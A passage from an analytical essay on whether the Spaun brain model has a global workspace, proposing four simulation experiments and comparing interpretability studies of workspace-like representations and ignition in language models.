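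Spaun's lists would be a particular problem because the workspace needs a separate group of neurons for each content. Lists of seven digits would require 10 million groups, one for each possible list. A modeller could instead use 70 groups, one for each digit at each position, and let groups for different positions be active together. But the workspace would then hold seven items at once, more than the one to four that Baars and colleagues allow. It would probably be better to leave lists in Spaun's existing memory and bring one digit at a time into the workspace.

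Even then, the broadcast would be selective. Chateau-Laurent and colleagues describe the content of their workspace as "selectively routed" to the processors that need it. The content can go to every processor except Visual, but a processor receives it only if a rule has opened its gate, and the router selects one rule at a time. When the 4 goes to Add, Subtract doesn't get it. So this model, whose makers designed it to implement the theory, would also fail the strict test in which every module receives the content immediately.

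The 2020 model has an advantage over Spaun because the restriction applies only at the last step. A single rule can send any item in the store to any processor with an incoming gate, and the items share a format that those processors can receive. In Spaun, a digit in memory has published paths to only some subsystems. If a workspace can have selective reception, as Juliani and colleagues' view seems to allow, the 2020 model qualifies more easily than Spaun.

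A module can also receive a message without using it. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, trained language models whose modules communicate through a workspace, then replaced some messages with ones from other inputs. In one example, the model must say where the football is. One module has the information that Jeff is in the room and Bill is in the hospital, and a message from another module identifies who has the football. In the original input, Jeff has it. The replacement message comes from an input in which Bill has it and is in the kitchen. A receiver that ignores the message will answer "room", one that only passes on the sender's answer will say "kitchen", and one that combines the message with its own information will say "hospital".

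He and Wu found all three kinds of behaviour in trained workspace models. Two of the models differed only in their training data, but one passed on answers and the other combined information. This difference wasn't apparent from their accuracy. Chateau-Laurent's spiking model mostly avoids this uncertainty, because its designer built Add to use whatever digit arrives. If Spaun's modellers added a workspace, its usefulness would likewise depend on what they built each subsystem to do with a digit it had never received before.

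Adding the 2020 model's workspace to Spaun would still not satisfy the neuronal version of the theory, because it would not create a loop in which distant areas keep the same content active together. The workspace network sustains its contents by exciting itself, without help from the processors, so Spaun would only gain one more area that sustains its own contents. If all the gates closed, the 6 would remain in the workspace while its trace in Add faded. Chateau-Laurent acknowledges that theorists usually describe workspace neurons as joined by excitatory connections, whereas this network also relies on inhibition.

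## Experiments that could be run on Spaun

Running Spaun could supply some relevant details that its published descriptions leave out, such as how the model responds to a faint or very brief image. It would also allow tests that nobody can do on a brain. Gaillard and colleagues could record only where doctors had placed electrodes, but a researcher can read every neuron in Spaun without disturbing it, and can cut any connection and later restore it. The researcher can also run the same trial with and without a change, using identical random settings, so that any difference in the results must come from the change.

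The four experiments below are proposals. Their results would apply to the model, and to brains only as far as the model resembles them.

### What it takes to run the model

The entry *A large-scale model of the functioning brain (spaun) (Eliasmith et al. 2012)* in ModelDB, an online collection of neuroscience models, lists Nengo as the simulation software but doesn't indicate whether the code runs with current versions. A paper presenting Nengo as a Python tool appeared after Spaun, so the 2012 code may need an older version or some conversion. Anyone who gets it running should first check that it reproduces a published result, such as 94% accuracy on unfamiliar digits.

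Each simulated second of the original model took 2.5 hours on a large computer cluster, according to Mundy's *Real time Spaun on SpiNNaker*. A trial with one digit lasts about three seconds, including the answer, so it would take about 7.5 hours to simulate. Fifty trials at each of eight image durations would take 3,000 hours, or 125 days, if they ran one after another. Newer hardware should be faster, and a researcher could leave out parts that a test doesn't need, such as the arm.

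SpiNNaker, the machine in Mundy's title, uses many small processors to simulate neurons in real time. Slides from a BCS (2013) talk estimated that Spaun would need 25,000 of these processors to run at normal speed. The estimate assumed about 500 inputs per neuron, or 1.25 billion connections in total. *BioSpaun* gives about 8 billion connections, so 25,000 processors would probably be too few unless the machine could store the connections in compressed form.

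### What happened when researchers damaged Spaun

*BioSpaun* shows that such experiments are practical. Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo replaced the simple neurons in parts of Spaun with detailed ones, each with 20 compartments and nine types of ion channel. They then simulated the effect of tetrodotoxin, a drug that blocks the sodium channels neurons use to fire.

In the first test, the detailed neurons formed the last stage of the visual hierarchy. Without the drug, digit recognition stayed at 94%. It fell only slightly when the drug blocked half of the sodium channels, but at 72% blockage it dropped to chance, 10%.

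The way the model reports a digit could produce this steep drop, which looks a little like the threshold in human masking experiments. Suppose an undamaged visual vector matches TWO with a strength of 0.8 and the next-best digit with 0.3. If damage halves both, the matches are 0.4 and 0.15, and the model still answers correctly. Errors become common only when the gap is small compared with the noise, so the vector could fade smoothly while accuracy stays high and then collapses. *BioSpaun* reports accuracy but not the strength of the vector, so its results can't show whether the vector faded smoothly or dropped suddenly.

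The second test blocked about 20% of the sodium channels in the memory that keeps track of the current task. In the counting task, the model stored both numbers and began to count, but often lost its record of the task and gave no answer. In the list task, it encoded the list and began to write, then stopped. Its accuracy was at chance after two items.

These failures support the earlier inference that the task memory sustains its state through its own feedback, but they don't prove it, because damage to one part of a larger loop would also interrupt that loop. *BioSpaun* also doesn't report whether the list was still in working memory when the writing stopped. If it was, the model still held the digits but could no longer use them.

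Another possible precedent comes from SciTechDaily's *Simulated Brain Performs Well at Simple Tasks*, which reports that the team deleted Spaun's neurons at the rate an ageing brain loses them and saw the same cognitive decline. However, *BioSpaun* attributes a result about ageing to a model of the full Raven's test built on the same architecture, so the press report may have confused that model with Spaun.

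### Proposal 1: show a digit for less time

Spaun's published tasks show every image for the same 150 milliseconds, so they provide no comparison between a digit that gets through and one that doesn't. The simplest way to make this comparison is to run the recognition task (A 1 [ 2 ] ? in Eliasmith and colleagues' poster about the model) and shorten only the digit's display time.

The experiment would measure how strongly each subsystem represents the digit on each trial, using v · TWO, where v is the vector that the subsystem's neurons represent. The measurement should be taken about 200 milliseconds after the digit disappears, when the direct response to the image should have faded. The table shows the expected values in working memory. The middle column assumes that the memory builds up with the 50-millisecond time constant of its synapses, and the last column places a threshold at 50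 milliseconds for illustration. Both ignore noise and later decay.

| Duration of the digit | If Spaun only routes contents | If the digit ignites a workspace |
|---|---|---|
| 25 ms | about 0.39 on every trial | near 0 on almost every trial |
| 50 ms | about 0.63 on every trial | near 0 on some trials, near 1 on others |
| 100 ms | about 0.86 on every trial | near 1 on most trials |
| 150 ms | about 0.95 on every trial | near 1 on almost every trial |

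If the workspace reading is right, the digit should be represented strongly in several subsystems on the same trials and weakly in all of them on the other trials. A split between strong and weak trials in working memory alone would not be enough to support that reading. A split only at the stage that turns images into concepts would be a local threshold. This experiment tests only the neuronal version of the theory, because the functional indicators don't require ignition.

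Adding a mask would make the experiment more like those on humans but harder to interpret. The opening bracket opens the storage gate, so Spaun might store the mask along with the digit. The mask should be a scrambled pattern, because a letter could trigger a rule.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, suggest a similar test for language models. They would show a model an image at different contrasts and check whether its proposed workspace switches on at a threshold while earlier stages respond gradually. At the threshold, repeated runs should split into two groups.

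Their article is a commentary on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). That study, from the AI company Anthropic, identified a set of vectors inside the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each tied to a word the model is disposed to produce. The model also uses these vectors in silent reasoning, which is the main reason for comparing them with a workspace.

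To look for something like ignition, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names, A and B, inside ordinary sentences:

input = (1 − α)B + αA

They increased α from 0 to 1 and measured where each layer's activity lay on the line between its response to pure B and its response to pure A. In early layers, the activity moved gradually along this line as α increased. In layers from about a third of the way through the model onward, it stayed near one end and then switched sharply to the other as α increased. With the most ambiguous blends, responses to individual prompts fell into two groups.

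This measure would work well on Spaun because it needs only the vectors in each subsystem. A researcher could blend images of a 4 and a 9 and follow the result from vision to memory. But the test shows how a system chooses between two contents, not whether a faint content enters a workspace at all. Spaun's concept stage might choose between a 4 and a 9 without help from the rest of the model, so a sharp switch there wouldn't be evidence of a workspace. Even for the language model, Dehaene and Naccache write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated", although they note that the later layers quickly settle on one interpretation.

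*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) presents a measure that is less useful for Spaun. Rahbar trained simple classifiers to read information, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, from each layer of 12 language models. The index is the steepness of an S-shaped curve fitted to the classifiers' accuracy across layers. It averaged 130 for standard transformers and 69 for Mamba, a design without attention. Shuffling the labels, which left the classifiers nothing real to learn, cut the overall average from 113 to 12.

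The shuffled labels are a good control, but the index has serious problems:

- By Rahbar's formula, a score of 130 means that accuracy makes most of its climb within 0.03 of a layer. Models have only whole layers, so their data can't support such a fine measurement.
- The fitting procedure reached its upper limit of 300 in 23% of cases, mostly when the input was so degraded that the classifiers were close to guessing.
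- Rahbar predicted that stronger inputs would give higher scores, but they didn't do so consistently. Several models had their highest scores after Rahbar had masked about 60% or more of the content words.

The index also measures how abruptly information appears from one layer to the next, whereas the masking experiments measure how abruptly the response changes as the stimulus gets stronger. A system with a perfectly graded response could still score highly if the information appeared at a single layer. Spaun's subsystems don't form a single stack of layers, so the index would not apply directly. Measuring how the strength of each subsystem's response changes with image duration would be closer to the human experiments.

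A threshold in the read-out can look like ignition, whatever the measure. If strengths are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 and the analysis counts everything above 0.5 as "present", the trials will seem to fall into two groups. Dividing each vector by its length causes a similar problem, because it makes a faint TWO look the same as a strong one. Running the same analysis on an artificial memory known to hold items at any strength would provide a control. If that memory also seems to ignite, the analysis is producing the effect.

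Spaun's gates could also produce two groups if noise determined whether a gate opened in time. Holding the gate open on every trial would test this. If the groups then merged, that would mean the gate had caused the split.

### Proposal 2: remove the input and cut the connections

In the second experiment, Spaun would store a single digit and then see a blank for five seconds before the question mark. The experimenter would again measure the strength of the digit in each subsystem, this time every 100 milliseconds.

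If Spaun only routes contents, working memory should be the only place that keeps the digit for long. With the reported time constant of 5 seconds, about 37% of the digit's strength should remain there at the end of the blank. On the neuronal workspace reading, several subsystems should keep the digit and help sustain it in one another.

Finding the digit in two places would not establish this, because working memory might simply be feeding a copy to the other subsystem. To find out, the researcher could repeat the trial with the same random settings and cut the connections one second into the blank, one direction at a time. Suppose that the digit is in working memory and in information decoding:

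- If decoding holds only a copy, cutting the path from memory to decoding makes the digit fade in decoding but not in memory. Cutting any path back to memory has little effect.
- If they sustain the digit together, cutting either direction makes it fade faster in both.

Cutting a connection also changes the total current to the receiving neurons, which could disrupt them even if the lost signal carried no information about the digit. As a control, the researcher could replace the connection's signal with a constant equal to its average. If the digit still fades faster, the cause is the loss of the signal's content rather than the change in current.

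The result might differ for a digit that Spaun is working on, such as the running total in the counting task. Cutting the larger loop between two counts would show whether the total depends on that loop. I expect the counting to stop and the total to stay in memory.

### Proposal 3: attach a new subsystem

The third experiment would add a small subsystem to Spaun, perhaps one that distinguishes odd digits from even ones, without adding any rules. If Spaun has a shared workspace, one connection to the workspace should give the new subsystem access to whatever it currently holds.

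Where the new subsystem connects could determine the result. If it connects through a gate that no rule opens, it receives nothing, and if it connects permanently to a memory, it receives everything in that memory, selected or not. The experiment should therefore try every possible connection point, one at a time, across all eight tasks. At each point, it would measure how often the new subsystem receives a digit that the winning rule has just moved, and how often it receives digits that no rule has moved.

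The earlier example of two memories shows why both measurements matter. If TWO is in memory 1 and SEVEN is in memory 2, a subsystem attached to memory 1 gets TWO even when Spaun has selected SEVEN. A subsystem attached to motor processing gets the selected digit but misses digits that rules send into storage. If Spaun has a global workspace, at least one attachment point should provide nearly all selected digits and few others. If Spaun only routes contents, every point should miss many selected digits or provide many unselected ones. Inspecting the code could provide much of this result without running any trials.

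In *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022) ran a related test on the Perceiver, an artificial neural network in which several modules exchange information with a shared store. The researchers trained four versions to recognise a digit in one quarter of an image, then moved the digit to another quarter, which fed a different module. The two versions that used attention to read from the modules still got 93% and 98% right, while the two with fixed connections got 6% and 8%.

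That is good evidence that a shared store can accept content from an unfamiliar source, but it doesn't test whether a new receiver can get content out, which is the question for Spaun. The test would also need changes because Spaun has one eye and sees one character at a time.

In Juliani and colleagues' most demanding task, the networks had to add marked digits or find the largest or smallest. They write that only the full Perceiver did better than chance, but their table lists the same average score, 56%, for the full Perceiver and a version without the step for processing information inside the store. The results therefore leave it unclear whether that step was necessary.

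Their seven tasks also measure only the networks' answers. One task, a form of the "n-back" test, is to report the digit from two steps earlier. *BioSpaun* mentions an n-back model built on Spaun's architecture. A system with good routing could pass such tests without a workspace, so high scores would show that Spaun is flexible but not how it shares information.

Gurnee and colleagues found that their model's layers amplified workspace vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and they took this as a sign of broadcast. The same calculation would be weaker evidence in Spaun. Its modellers designed its connections to carry many different vectors, so a digit has no obvious need for special amplification. The connection strengths also don't show which gates are open.

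Shared input can also look like broadcast. If vision sends a 4 separately to working memory and to the basal ganglia, both represent the 4 at about the same time, although neither has received it from the other or from a common workspace.

Swapping the content provides a control. In an experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe, Gurnee and colleagues had their model read a Spanish passage and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But it kept writing in Spanish when it continued the passage, which is a more automatic process.

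A researcher could replace FOUR with NINE in Spaun's suspected workspace just after a rule selects FOUR, while leaving the image unchanged. Subsystems that get the digit from the workspace should switch to NINE, and those that get it directly from vision should keep FOUR. If only one subsystem switched, Spaun would have routed the digit to that subsystem rather than broadcast it, even if many other parts had contained a 4 beforehand.

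### Proposal 4: disable the gates

In the last experiment, the researcher would let Spaun store a list and then silence all its thalamic cells for one second, which should shut every gate. The researcher would then measure which digits each subsystem still represented and whether it could use them.

If Spaun only routes contents, the list should stay in working memory and vision should continue to process images. The arm might finish a movement it had already begun. But a question mark shown during that second should produce no recall, because Spaun couldn't send the list to information decoding. If Spaun wrote the list correctly after the thalamus recovered, the digits must have survived while they were inaccessible.

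If Spaun has a global workspace, the most recently selected digit should remain available to several subsystems for at least a short time without another round of selection. But in Chateau-Laurent's 2020 model, the workspace would keep its content if the gates closed, while the processors would no longer receive it. If Spaun's subsystems lost access to the digit, that would therefore be evidence against a broadcast that continues after the gates close, but not against every kind of workspace.

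Gurnee and colleagues' study is a useful precedent for the controls. A model's attention heads carry information between positions in a text. When the researchers disabled the 1% of heads that were best at relaying workspace content, the model reported a concept they had inserted 9% of the time, down from 54%. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers didn't reduce that rate. The damage was fairly selective, since the model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% in the control.

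For Spaun, the equivalent control would silence the same number of thalamic cells, but ones for rules that the task doesn't use. If Spaun could still do the list task, the failure in the main experiment would be due to losing particular gates rather than to losing neurons in general. If there are too few unused cells to match the full shutdown, the researcher could compare smaller groups of equal size.

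A companion test could hold all the gates open. Every digit would then reach as many parts of Spaun as possible, but might be less useful there. If TWO and SEVEN reached motor processing with equal strength, their sum, TWO + SEVEN, would match both digits equally well, and Spaun might draw either one or neither. A workspace would have to prevent this by selecting one content before broadcasting it, so the test would show whether anything in Spaun besides the gates can make that selection.
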